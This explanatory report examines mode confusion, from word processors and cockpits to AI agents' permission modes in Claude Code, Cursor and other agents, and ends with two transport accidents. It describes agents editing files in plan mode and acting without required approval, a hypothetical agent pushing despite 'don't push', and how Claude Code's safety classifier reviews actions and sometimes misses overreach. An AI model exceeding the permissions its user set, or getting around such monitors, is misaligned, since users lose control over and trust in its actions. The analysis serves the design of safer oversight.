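# Mode confusion in AI agents: mistaken beliefs about what an agent is permitted to do

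## What modes are and how people lose track of them

Mode confusion is a false belief, or an uncertainty, about which of several operating states a machine is in or what that state does. Researchers first studied it in simple computer programs such as word processors, and later in aircraft, whose pilots sometimes lost track of what the automation was doing. It now also arises with AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks on a person's computer. An agent's settings determine how much it does without asking.

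One user ran into this in a March 2026 version of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In Cursor's plan mode, the agent writes a plan before it changes any code. While discussing a heading for the plan, the user typed "let's use it", meaning that the agent should add the heading to the document. The agent instead carried out the whole plan and changed files. Baumgarten, in *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing; user meant "update plan" not "execute"*, reported being "surprised that edits were possible at all in Plan mode".

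That report describes two separate problems. The agent mistook a remark about wording for an order to start work. The user also mistakenly believed that the mode blocked edits until he gave an explicit order, and he would have been wrong about this even if the agent had understood the remark.

### Modes in interface design

A mode is a state of a system that changes how the system responds to the same input or situation. For example, a letter key produces a capital when caps lock is on.

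Larry Tesler, who helped develop cut and paste at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, spent years trying to remove modes from software. *The Smalltalk Environment* (Tesler, 1981) defines a mode as a lasting state of the interface that is not tied to any particular object and "has no role other than to place an interpretation on operator ...".

Larry Tesler's *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste* explains how modes cause trouble. In NLS, an editor from the 1960s, the user typed D for delete and W for word, then clicked on the word. Until the click, the program waited in a mode that the user had to keep track of. In some editors the letter keys could either enter text or issue commands, so a person who wrongly believed the program was in text mode could type a sentence and set off a string of commands. Users also got stuck because different modes had different exits.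 In Gypsy, the editor Tesler built with Tim Mott, the user selected the word first and then cut it, and later word processors made this order common. Tesler conceded that modes can work well in a drawing program if choosing one resembles picking up a brush and the current mode is shown where the user is already looking.

Jef Raskin, who began Apple's Macintosh project, defined modes partly by the user's attention. According to his definition, reproduced on DePaul University's course page *Modes*, an interface is modal for a given gesture if it can respond to that gesture in several ways depending on its state, and if "the current state of the interface is not the user's locus of attention", meaning the thing the user is attending to. By this test, the same editor is modal for a typist who has just come back from a phone call, but not for one who is thinking about the insert key as she presses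 it. An engineer can apply Tesler's definition by reading the program, but applying Raskin's also requires knowing what the user is attending to, which is harder to find out.

A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the person assumes the system is in, but is wrong in the mode it is in. *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992) credits Donald Norman with first defining the term in 1981. It gives examples from outside computing: pressing fast-forward on a video recorder that is recording, or turning the ignition key of a car whose engine is already running.

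Counting such slips misses part of the problem. A person can hold a false belief about the mode for an hour without making an error as a result. They can also identify the mode correctly but only after some doubt, so Sellen and colleagues treat the time and effort of working out the mode as something to measure in its own right. Mode confusion is the wider term for both the false belief and the doubt, whether or not an error follows.

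Sellen and colleagues doubted that designers could eliminate modes. Even the supposedly modeless Macintosh had them. With nothing selected, typing usually did little, but with a file selected, the same keys could rename it. The researchers also distinguished modes that the user holds in place, such as by keeping a foot pedal down, from modes that the system maintains. An agent's permission setting is the second kind, so the user has no physical reminder of it an hour later.

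According to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, a mode error requires both a user who loses track of the machine's configuration and a machine that gives the same input different meanings in different configurations.

### When the machine changes its own mode

Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argue that highly automated machines created a new type of mode problem. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a NASA report that contains the earlier manuscript, begin with the example of a word processor, which reacts only to the person typing and lets them work at their own pace. A mode error there is an error of commission, meaning that the user does something and it comes out wrong.

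Pilots can program an airliner's flight management system to fly the aircraft from takeoff through landing. The system's mode can change because a pilot commands it, because the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, or because the system intervenes to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe configuration. A change the operator did not command is called an indirect mode change, whether the system makes it itself or it happens as a side effect of something else. Side effects can be hard to foresee. For example, Sarter and Woods describe a descent mode that can be activated in three ways, one of which is selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft is approaching its previous target altitude.

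Because the machine acts between commands, a person can also make a mistake by doing nothing. A pilot who does not know which mode the aircraft is in may fail to step in when it starts to do something unwanted. This kind of error is harder for the pilot to notice and for an investigator to find because there is no mistaken keystroke.

Mode awareness means knowing the current mode, what it does and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods consider this anticipation essential. During a long cruise, pilots check the mode display when they expect a change rather than watching it continuously, so they need to know when to expect one. A pilot who wrongly expects no change doesn't look, and so misses both the change and the evidence that the expectation was wrong.

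On their account, keeping track of modes gets harder as the number of modes grows, partly because there is more to know. A pilot has at least five ways to change altitude, at different levels of automation, and must know how each one flies the aircraft, when to use it and how to switch smoothly to another. The displays have also become harder to read. Early systems had one overall mode for each function and showed it in one place. Later systems spread the indications over several displays, each covering one subsystem, while the modes themselves interact. In one cockpit, pilots enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle in the same window, where 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees look almost the same.

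The crew can also miss a wrong setting because its effect may appear long after the input, and because designers have removed some of the older cues, such as moving throttles. Two pilots share the controls, so the result of the next entry can depend on earlier entries that only one of them remembers. The extra work also falls mostly in the busiest minutes of a flight, especially the final approach.

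Sarter and Woods trace the failures to two sources and hold designers responsible for both. The first is "buggy" mental models, which are wrong or incomplete ideas of how the modes work and affect one another. The second is opaque indications, which are displays that contain the data but leave the pilot to work out what the data means. Better training can repair a mental model, but it does little to help a pilot with a display that takes too long to interpret during an approach.

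Sarter and Woods explain why people lose track of modes but do not establish how often it happens. Their main evidence is surprises that airline pilots recounted, observations of pilots converting to a new type of cockpit, and a simulator experiment with twenty pilots. They also caution against treating awareness as a single faculty, because they regard the word as a label for several mental activities, including directing attention and keeping track of everything that is acting on the machine.

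### Agents and their permission modes

An AI agent consists of a language model and a set of tools. The user describes a task in ordinary words. The model chooses an action, such as reading a file or running a command, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. The model then chooses the next action. This cycle can run for many steps without further input from the user. The agent can interrupt it with an approval prompt, which is a request for the user's permission to take one action.

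A permission mode is a named setting that determines which actions need approval. The table describes the main modes in Claude Code, a programming agent, based on the September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Permission mode | What the agent does without asking |
| :--- | :--- |
| Manual | Reads files, but asks before most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Reads and edits files in the working folder, and runs common file commands such as move, copy and delete there |
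| Plan | Reads, explores and writes a plan, but normally cannot edit source files until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | Nearly everything, while a second model, the classifier, reviews actions such as shell commands and blocks some |
| Bypass | Nearly everything, with no review |

Other vendors offer similar sets. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, for instance, covers an agent with agent, plan, ask and edit modes.

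An agent's permission state is everything it can do at a given moment without asking. The mode, rules, sandbox and automatic checks together determine it, so a user can read the mode correctly off the screen and still be wrong about the permission state. For example, a user can add a rule that forbids a particular tool in every mode, including bypass. A sandbox, which confines commands to part of the machine, has a setting that lets many commands run in manual mode without a prompt. If the user started the session with bypass available, plan mode does not block edits. The model is still instructed only to plan, but an edit it attempts goes through.

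Users can also restrict an agent by stating a limit in the conversation, such as "don't push" (don't send the code to the shared repository). The software may not enforce a stated limit. In auto mode, the classifier treats it as grounds for blocking an action, but it rereads the conversation at each check instead of storing a rule. Anthropic warns that the limit can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation and drops the message that contained it.

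Permission modes only partly fit Tesler's definition. They affect what the agent can do in response to an input such as "let's use it", but they also govern what it does during long stretches without input, and in that respect they are more like cockpit modes. During a background run, when the agent works while the user does something else, the user may not see the mode label. A handoff passes work between user and agent, between agents, or between devices or sessions. It can separate the work from the history of its settings, much as one pilot may not know what the other has entered.

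The comparison with airline pilots has limits. Pilots train for the type of aircraft they fly, while people can start using an agent with no training. Pilots also give instructions by turning knobs and entering numbers, while an agent's user types sentences that can be either remarks or orders.

Approval prompts may help people keep track of modes. Sarter and Woods considered a stricter version for cockpits, in which every member of the team, human or machine, must agree to each input before it takes effect. They thought it could help people predict what the automation would do, but would also give them back much of the work that automation was meant to remove. Approval prompts create extra work for people using agents too, and Anthropic recommends auto mode for long tasks and for reducing "prompt fatigue".

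### Four things that can disagree

Four things can differ from one another during a session: the actual permissions, the permissions shown on screen, the permissions the user believes are in effect, and the permissions the model acts as if it has.

Sometimes the display itself is wrong. Before version 2.1.202 of Claude Code, a phone following a local session could show the wrong mode. Only the label was wrong, and approval prompts still followed the real mode. According to Anthropic, such a session still does not report a switch into bypass mode, so the phone continues to show a different mode.

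A language model's instructions about its mode are part of the text it works from, called its context. Ronacher (2025), a programmer who examined Claude Code's plan mode, found that recurring messages reminded the model it was in read-only mode, but the tools for writing files remained available. Such reminders can fail because, as a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Another PLAN-mode disaster* explains, a model may get the mode wrong due to the content or size of its context. If the model then tries to edit a file, the edit goes through unless the software blocks it.

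Mode confusion is a user's mistaken belief about the mode or what it permits. For example, a user who thinks plan mode bars all edits is confused if bypass is available in the session, even if the agent behaves correctly and never edits a file.

An agent ignoring a limit is different from a user being confused about its mode. Suppose a user types "don't push", knowing that only the model's compliance prevents a push, and the agent pushes anyway. The agent overstepped, but the user understood the limit correctly. If the user had believed that the instruction technically blocked pushing, the case would also involve mode confusion, though the list of the agent's actions would be the same.

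A software fault, in which the product departs from its own rules, can produce mode confusion. A Cursor user reported in *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage* that the agent had begun to create files although the user had never approved the plan. If the report is accurate, the user understood plan mode correctly, but their belief about the current mode became false when the mode switched. Calling this mode confusion does not imply that anyone is to blame.

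The boundary is not always clear in practice. In *Cursor started plan implementation and editing files without leaving Plan mode*, Cursor replied that the model took "Do it" as a signal to start building, but also attributed the case to a known class of bugs with automatic mode switching. Baumgarten's report is similarly ambiguous, because Cursor's staff first asked about a setting that allows automatic mode changes.

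A user in manual mode who knows that the agent asks first, but clicks "yes" out of habit without reading, has failed to check one action and may have no false belief about the mode. The same habit can cause mode confusion, because some of Claude Code's prompts offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode" alongside plain approval. A user who picks that option without reading it will keep expecting prompts, most of which will no longer appear.

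These cases are hard to tell apart afterwards because the software does not store what the user believed. A session record (the stored log of user messages, agent messages, actions, approvals and settings from one piece of work with an agent) shows what the agent did and often which mode was on. It shows what the user believed only if the user happened to write it down or someone used a belief probe, a short question that asks the user, during or just after the work, what the agent is doing or is allowed to do.

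## How an AI agent's permissions change during its work

An analyst can study a product's rules and look for ordinary sequences of events after which a sensible person would be mistaken about what the agent may do. Because no users take part, this analysis can show where mode confusion could occur, but not whether anyone has experienced it.

### Comparing the machine with the user's idea of it

Asaf Degani, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, described a method for checking whether a user's understanding of a machine matches its behavior in *Taming HAL* (2004) and, in mathematical form, in papers with the engineer Michael Heymann. The analyst draws the machine as a set of states joined by transitions, and labels each transition with the event that causes it, such as a button press or a sensor reading. The analyst then draws a simpler diagram of the machine as the user understands it from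 the manual, the training and the display, and runs the same events through both diagrams to see whether they stay in agreement.

One of Degani's examples is a car's cruise control. Suppose a driver sets it to 60 miles per hour and then presses the accelerator to overtake. The pedal overrides the cruise control without switching it off. After a few minutes at 70, the driver may have forgotten about it, because the car has been responding to the pedal as usual. On the exit ramp, the driver lifts their foot and expects the car to keep slowing down, but it slows to 60 and stays there. The cruise control has separate "off" and "overridden" states that feel identical while the driver's foot is down, and the driver's mental model has one state for both.

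A user's diagram can leave out a great deal as long as it preserves the distinction the user needs for the task. For the driver, that distinction is whether the car will slow down or hold its speed. Let q be the machine's actual state and u the state the user thinks it is in. An event e moves the machine from q to M(q, e) and the user's idea of it from u to U(u, e). The design passes if q and u fall on the same side of that distinction in every pair (q, u) that a sequence of events can produce. Degani and Heymann use the term "error state" for a pair that fails this test. They also look for events that change the machine but are missing from the user's diagram, and for events that have no effect although the user expects one.

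Checking every pair by hand soon becomes impractical. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, used a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach and reports any sequence of events that breaks a stated condition. In *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002), he gave the program a description of the MD-88 airliner's autopilot and a pilot's simple model of it, in which an autopilot set to level off at an altitude would do so. The program found a sequence in which it didn't. As the aircraft neared the altitude, the autopilot changed modes by itself, and a pilot who then adjusted the climb rate cancelled the levelling off. Human-factors researchers already knew of this surprise, so the result showed that the program could find a real problem.

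The answer depends on the user model the analyst supplies. Rushby could take his user model from training materials or from experts. People who use AI agents often have no training, so an analyst has to guess the user model from on-screen labels and from how the product used to work.

The user of an AI agent needs to know whether its next action will run unchecked, go to a classifier, bring up a prompt or be refused. Claude Code is a good case to analyze because Anthropic documents its permission rules in detail, although the software may not always follow them.

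### What auto mode checks

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview in March, and the company made it generally available in July. Each action goes through a fixed series of checks, and the first one that applies decides the outcome. Claude Code checks the user's rules first. A deny rule forbids the action, an ask rule forces a prompt, and an allow rule approves the action. If no rule applies, reads and edits inside the working folder go ahead, except edits to a few protected files such as the agent's configuration. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to a classifier. When the classifier blocks an action, the model receives a reason and usually tries something else.

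According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, ordinary edits to source files skip the classifier, a second model that checks the agent's actions, because users can review these edits later in version control. A user who thinks the classifier checks everything is therefore mistaken.

Users can also misunderstand the rules they set. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and gives specific rules no priority over general ones. If a user denies all commands for a cloud service and then allows one harmless command, Claude Code still blocks that command. If the user changes a rule while the agent is working, the change takes effect at the agent's next action.

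The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's instruction file. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that the agent could not argue the classifier into approving something, and left out the contents of files and web pages the agent has read because they might contain hostile instructions.

Unlike a cruise control, which follows fixed rules, a classifier makes judgements that nobody can fully predict. Anthropic tested an early version of its classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and reported that it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. It also let through 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. That second sample is small, and Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model, so the figures may not describe the current product. They do show that "auto" does not name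 a fixed list of permitted actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise a force push, which overwrites a branch's shared history.

Users can also overestimate what they have permitted. Typing "you can force-push" does not lift the classifier's block on force pushes. Anthropic requires the message to name specifics such as the branch, and an approval normally covers a single action. In Degani and Heymann's scheme, this is an event that the user wrongly expects to have an effect.

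The list of blocked actions also changes between releases. Anthropic's classifier originally blocked any direct push to a repository's default branch, which usually holds the main copy of the code. Version 2.1.203 allowed routine pushes there, and since version 2.1.211 the classifier has allowed pushes to almost any branch of the repository, subject to checks on their content. A user who knows only the original rule would now be wrong about what the agent may do, even though the mode has the same name.

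People working in manual mode often write allow rules to reduce the number of prompts, such as one that lets every Python command run. A Python command can do almost anything on a computer, so in auto mode this rule would let dangerous commands skip the classifier. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code therefore suspends allow rules that cover all shell commands, a whole programming language or the scripts run by a package manager. Narrow rules, such as one for a project's test command, stay in force. The broad rules return when the user leaves auto mode.

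As a result, manual mode can be looser than auto mode. The classifier reviews a Python command in auto mode, but the same command can run without a prompt or a review in manual mode, where the allow rule is active again. A user who switches to manual mode for closer control has less control over Python commands.

### When auto mode pauses

If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, it pauses and Claude Code starts prompting the user. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the session total keeps growing until it triggers a pause. Users cannot change these limits, which Anthropic describes as a safeguard against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want.

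Auto mode therefore has two hidden counters. The count of consecutive blocks can be 0, 1 or 2 and the total can be anything from 0 to 19, so the single label "auto mode" covers up to 60 combinations. In most of them, another block just makes the agent try something else, but in the rest it makes Claude Code turn to the user.

Approving the resulting prompt lets the action run and also resumes auto mode. A user who thought the pause had returned the session to manual mode would expect a prompt for the next command too, and would usually not get one. Sarter and Woods found the same pattern in cockpits, where an input made for one purpose could also change the mode.

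It is unclear whether the broad allow rules return during a pause. Anthropic restores them "when you leave auto mode", and according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they apply again once the user switches to another mode. During a pause, prompts resume, but the user has not switched modes. If the rules do return, a Python command could run unreviewed just after the classifier has blocked the agent three times; otherwise, the user would presumably get a prompt for it. Testing a running installation could settle the question.

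Pauses are probably uncommon, so users have few chances to learn how they work. If the early false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent still held, twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average. Three false blocks in a row are more likely than they would be if errors were independent, because a blocked agent often tries another way to reach the same goal.

When a run reached a limit with no user present to prompt, Anthropic originally ended the process. Under the current rule, the agent keeps working without the blocked action. Someone who remembers the earlier rule and finds an overnight run still going could wrongly conclude that it never reached the limit.

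### One session, step by step

The table follows a terminal session in a November 2026 version of Claude Code. The user last worked with it in July, when new sessions started in manual mode. They have an allow rule for Python commands and have not set a starting mode. The beliefs in the last column are guesses based on the labels and the July version.

| Event | Actual permission state | What the screen shows | User's likely belief |
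| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| The session starts | Auto: edits in the working folder run, the classifier reviews most commands, and the Python rule is inactive | "Auto mode on", plus a one-time notice | The agent will ask before it edits (false) |
| The classifier blocks a command | Auto, with one block counted | A notification | The agent will now ask for approval (usually false) |
| The classifier blocks the next two attempts | Auto, paused; the status of the Python rule is unclear | A permission prompt | The session is back in manual mode (false) |
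| The user approves the prompted action | Auto, with the Python rule inactive | The prompt closes | The next command will also bring a prompt (usually false) |
| The user presses Shift+Tab once | Manual, with the Python rule active | "Manual mode on" | Every command now needs approval (false for Python) |
| The user presses Shift+Tab twice more | Plan: the software blocks edits and the classifier reviews commands | "Plan mode on" | The agent will ask before it runs a command (usually false) |
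| The user approves the plan with the option "Yes, and use auto mode" | Auto, with the Python rule inactive | "Auto mode on" | The session is back in manual mode, as it was before planning (false) |

Reading the mode label would correct the mistakes at the start and end of this session. It would not help after the switch to manual mode, because the Python rule, not the mode, lets the commands through. It is harder to tell whether reading the label would help during the pause, because Anthropic says that prompts return but not what happens to the label.

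Shift+Tab can also cause a traditional mode error. It normally exits plan mode without approving anything, but if the agent has just presented its plan and is waiting for an answer, it approves the plan. Anthropic tells users to press Escape first, but someone trying to abandon a plan could start it by pressing Shift+Tab just after the plan appears.

### Which mode a session starts in

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Its evidence for the change included a test in which the classifier caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through its API or other companies' clouds kept the old default at first, to give administrators time to review the change. From version 2.1.283, the new default applies to interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code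 editor on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team customers.

The change made many returning users' beliefs false even though they had done nothing. Claude Code shows a notice the first time the new default applies. In the terminal, it appears once, at the top of the session, while in VS Code it stays until the user dismisses it. Users who had saved a different default keep it, although Claude Code may ask them once whether to switch.

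A Claude Code terminal session starts in the mode set by an option typed at launch, if there is one. Otherwise it uses the mode in the settings files, or the built-in default if they don't specify one. A project's settings file, if it has one, overrides the user's personal file.

This order can unexpectedly override a user's choice. Suppose the personal file sets manual mode and the project's file sets auto. Claude Code rejects "auto" from a project file. According to Anthropic, it then uses the built-in default, which is now auto for most users, rather than the personal file's setting. The session therefore starts in auto mode even though the user chose manual. If the project's file sets bypass mode instead, the session starts in manual.

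The same project can also start in different modes in different programs. As Anthropic described the rules in September, the VS Code extension does not use the project's file to choose a starting mode and may reuse the mode the user last picked. The desktop app saves a mode for each folder. In both programs, auto mode carries over to later sessions once the user picks it, but plan mode lasts for one session. A user who picks plan mode and expects the program to save that choice could start the next session in auto.

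Some settings in Claude Code have misleading names. In configuration files, manual mode is still called "default", even though auto is now the default. The "don't ask" mode refuses any action that would otherwise trigger a prompt, although its name sounds like permission to act without asking. It is meant for automated jobs with a fixed list of approved actions. The status bar marks it with the same double arrow as auto and bypass.

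The mode can also change for reasons outside the user's control. If auto mode is unavailable, for instance because the chosen model does not support it, the session starts in manual mode. A user who starts a long task and walks away could come back to find it waiting at a prompt. An administrator can also turn auto mode off during a session, and Claude Code then displays a message. Before version 2.1.251, the session stayed in auto mode until it ended.

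### What plan mode prevents

A product can implement plan mode by instructing the model not to make changes, by blocking edits in software, or both. Users can't tell from the label which protection they have, and some have complained about agents that edited files in plan mode.

In Claude Code, plan mode normally blocks edits, but in terminal sessions with bypass available, it is only an instruction to the model. In the VS Code chat panel and in runs without an interactive terminal, plan mode blocks edits even when bypass is available.

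Commands follow separate rules. If auto mode is available, the classifier normally reviews commands during planning, and approved ones run without a prompt. If it is unavailable, Claude Code asks before running anything outside a fixed set of read-only commands. According to Anthropic, versions 2.1.212 to 2.1.217 asked whether or not auto mode was available, unless bypass was available. Someone who learned plan mode from those versions would expect prompts that no longer appear.

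When a user approves a plan, the option they pick also sets the agent's next mode. One option normally reads "Yes, and use auto mode". If auto mode is unavailable, an option that accepts edits automatically replaces it, and if the user started the session with bypass enabled, an option that switches to bypass replaces it. A user who picks this option by its position in the list could end up in any of the three modes. Anthropic reduces the risk by naming the resulting mode in the option, with bypass in capital letters. Another option lets the user approve each edit.

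### Working without the user

An agent can become stricter or more permissive when no user is present. In manual mode, an agent normally asks the user to approve certain actions, but a run with no user refuses them unless a rule or a program supplies the approval. In auto mode, Claude Code normally prompts the user the first time the agent uses its file-reading tools outside the working folder. A background run skips that prompt and allows the read.

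Claude Code has a third approach for commands that it recognises as deleting something critical, such as the user's home folder. In auto and bypass modes, it shows a terminal prompt with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if nobody answers. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further such commands immediately until the user sends a new message. The user may return to find no open prompt, even though several actions needed approval.

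Developers who build applications on Claude Code can have a program, rather than a person, approve or refuse the agent's actions. Claude Code sends some requests to that program even in bypass mode, for example when an organisation requires approval for a connected service. An approval in a session record may therefore have come from software without any user knowing about it.

An agent can also delegate part of its work to a subagent, another agent with its own instructions. Anthropic's built-in subagents inherit the permission rules of the parent conversation. Users can create their own subagents and give each one a permission mode, but that setting has no effect when the parent conversation is in auto mode. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, reports that accept edits and bypass modes also override it, and that bypass mode spreads to other agents working as a team.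 Soldani is the book's only author and wrote it with AI assistance, though he checked it against Anthropic's documentation. If he is right, a user who sets up a reviewer in plan mode and calls it from any of these modes is wrong about what the reviewer may do.

In auto mode, the classifier reviews a subagent's task before the subagent starts, and the subagent's actions then go through the same checks as the parent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and final report. If the classifier finds a problem in this final review, the parent still receives the report, with a warning attached.

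Anthropic added the check on the task because, inside a subagent, the parent agent's instructions replace the user's messages, so any task can look as if the user authorised it. If the user types "don't push" and the parent agent leaves that out of its instructions, the classifier might also review the subagent's actions without that limit in its input. Soldani notes that some subagents start with a copy of the whole conversation, which would preserve the limit. A user who has not studied how the subagent starts cannot know whether the limit carried over.

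### Moving to another device

A user can continue working with an agent from a phone in two ways that look similar but give the agent different permissions. With Remote Control, the agent keeps working on the user's computer, and the phone shows its prompts. In a cloud session, the agent works on a remote machine.

According to Anthropic's September documentation, a user in a Remote Control session can select manual, accept edits or plan mode from the phone, but not auto or bypass. A user who switches out of auto mode on the phone can turn it back on only at the computer. Mode changes made on the phone also apply at the computer, so a user may return to find it in a different mode than before.

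Cloud sessions offer accept edits, plan and auto modes. They have no manual mode because they pre-approve file edits in every mode. A user who manually approves each edit on a laptop would lose that check when starting the same work in the cloud. The menu shows "accept edits", but the user may not realise that this replaces manual mode. If a settings file requests bypass or "don't ask" mode, cloud sessions ignore the request and show no message.

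### How other agents handle permissions

The same kinds of mismatch appear in other products. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They created test accounts, granted a few permissions, gave the agents tasks and repeated the tasks under each available setting. They then withdrew the permissions and checked whether the agents had lost access.

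| Product | What the user could set | Where the setting could mislead |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "needs approval" or "blocked" for each permission | Under "needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking |
| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Access to folders and permission to delete files | Old sessions kept their permissions when the user reopened them |
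| ChatGPT in chat mode | Approval of each action covered by a permission, with no way to approve in advance | OpenAI's safety checks could refuse an action that the user had requested |
| ChatGPT in agent mode | No permission settings for the remote browser | It could use Gmail without the approval that chat mode required |
| Codex, OpenAI's programming agent | Approval by the user or automatic review, which was off by default | Automatic review covered every tool in the session, so the user could not limit it to one |

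The Claude chatbot result is the clearest mismatch between a setting and its effect. A user who selects "needs approval" has good reason to expect to be asked first, but Michael and Roesner found a log entry showing that the software had marked the draft as not needing approval. When they asked Claude why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. They found no way to turn off this automatic review without removing access to the tool.

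In Cowork, new sessions did not inherit permissions from earlier ones, which could lead a user to think that a permission had expired. Cowork's warning also implied that starting a new task would remove the permission, but reopening the old session brought it back. Michael and Roesner found no way to permanently revoke file access within the app, so a user would have to rely on the operating system or uninstall Cowork.

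Automatic review was more obvious in Codex because it had a visible setting that the user could turn off at any time. But a user who turned it on to avoid prompts for one tool might not realize that it also handed over decisions about all the other tools in that session. ChatGPT's two modes could cause a different confusion, because a user who approved each action in chat mode might expect to do the same in agent mode.

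Two researchers ran these checks by hand on a few tasks and could not inspect the products' internal code. The repeated Claude result is good evidence that the mismatch existed at the time, but the study did not measure how often it occurred or how many users noticed. Later updates may also have changed the products. Anthropic's October plan to make auto mode the default in most Claude apps came after the tests.

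Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research proposals and prototypes that let users set permissions for agents. They compared how users state their wishes, how each system turns those wishes into rules and how it enforces them. Twelve systems enforced the rules through fixed checks or the user's own decisions rather than a language model. Fixed checks are easier to draw as a state diagram because they give the same answer for the same action under the same rule. They do not ensure that the rule matches what the user wanted, especially in systems that use a language model to predict the user's wishes from a request.

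Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after setting it, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. Two other systems turned a user's decision about one action into a rule for later actions, and users could not prevent or reverse this. A user of such a system might approve a single action and unknowingly approve similar ones later.

Claude Code handles one case of this more openly. Its permission prompt for reading outside the working folder lets the user answer for the current read alone or for all later ones. Blocking all such reads saves a setting that applies in every later session and permission mode. Users can see in the prompt that the block will last, but those who have forgotten their answer months later may not know why the agent cannot open a file.

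## Accident and incident reports

Accident and incident reports describe people who were wrong about what a machine would do, whereas a product's rules show only where such mistakes are possible. The most thorough reports concern transport accidents, where official investigators can test the equipment, examine its records and question the crew. Reports about AI agents are usually much less detailed, and are often just a forum post or a database entry.

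The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated an air crash in which a pilot misunderstood what a mode did. It also investigated a ship's grounding in which the officers understood a mode but did not know their equipment had entered it.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco. A trainee captain was flying, supervised by a captain on his first flight as an instructor, and a third pilot was observing. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) reports that the trainee, trying to descend faster, selected an autopilot mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to a preselected altitude. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.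 Moving the levers also put the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed.

The 777 shows HOLD on the panel that lists the active modes. Informa Markets explains that in this mode the autothrottle's motors disengage from the levers, which stay where they are until the pilot or the flight control system moves them. HOLD therefore refers to the levers and is not a warning about speed. None of the three pilots noticed the mode change.

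At 500 feet, the aircraft was flying at 137 knots, the correct approach speed, but it had been slowing quickly and the engines were still idling. The crew realised at about 200 feet that it was too low and too slow. They did not try to abort the landing until the aircraft was below 100 feet, when it could no longer climb away. It hit the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

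The pilots survived, so investigators could ask them what they had believed. According to UPI's *NTSB: Autopilot, autothrottle off at time of Asiana 214 crash* (2013), the trainee thought the autothrottle was "always working", even in HOLD. FlightGlobal reported that he was "astonished" that it had not maintained speed. His colleagues had made the same assumption. Cox, the NTSB investigator responsible for flight operations, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that all three pilots said shortly after the crash that the autothrottle should have engaged by itself and held the approach speed.

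These answers suggest a more noticeable display might not have been enough. A pilot who saw HOLD but believed the autothrottle would still protect the speed would have had no reason to act.

Training had not reliably corrected the belief either. Two pilots who had taken a class with the trainee that April told investigators that an instructor had warned them that the autothrottle would not re-engage from HOLD. The trainee himself said he was not very confident about the system and felt he should study more. FlightGlobal noted that other 777 and 787 pilots had shared the misunderstanding. The NTSB named the system's complexity, and its poor description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, as a contributing factor that made mode error more likely.

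Turning off the flight directors, which display steering guidance, could also have prevented the loss of speed, even without the pilots intending it. Each pilot has a flight director switch, and if both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have changed to a mode that maintained 137 knots. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of turning both off on a visual approach and then turning one back on, but the instructor followed it loosely, and the two switches were never off together. To use the switches this way deliberately, a pilot would have needed to know that they could also change how the engines behaved.

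Mode confusion was only one of the causes. The NTSB also blamed the crew for managing the descent badly, not monitoring the airspeed and aborting the landing too late, and it listed fatigue as a contributing factor. A pilot who knew nothing about HOLD would still have seen the problem on the airspeed display. But a pilot who trusts the autothrottle to maintain the speed has less reason to keep checking the display.

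### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the receiver's antenna cable came loose and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading since the last known point and leaves out drift caused by wind and current. According to the NTSB (1997), the autopilot was not programmed to detect the switch, and it stopped correcting for drift. The ship ran aground near Nantucket at 22:25 the next evening, more than 33 hours after the switch and about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

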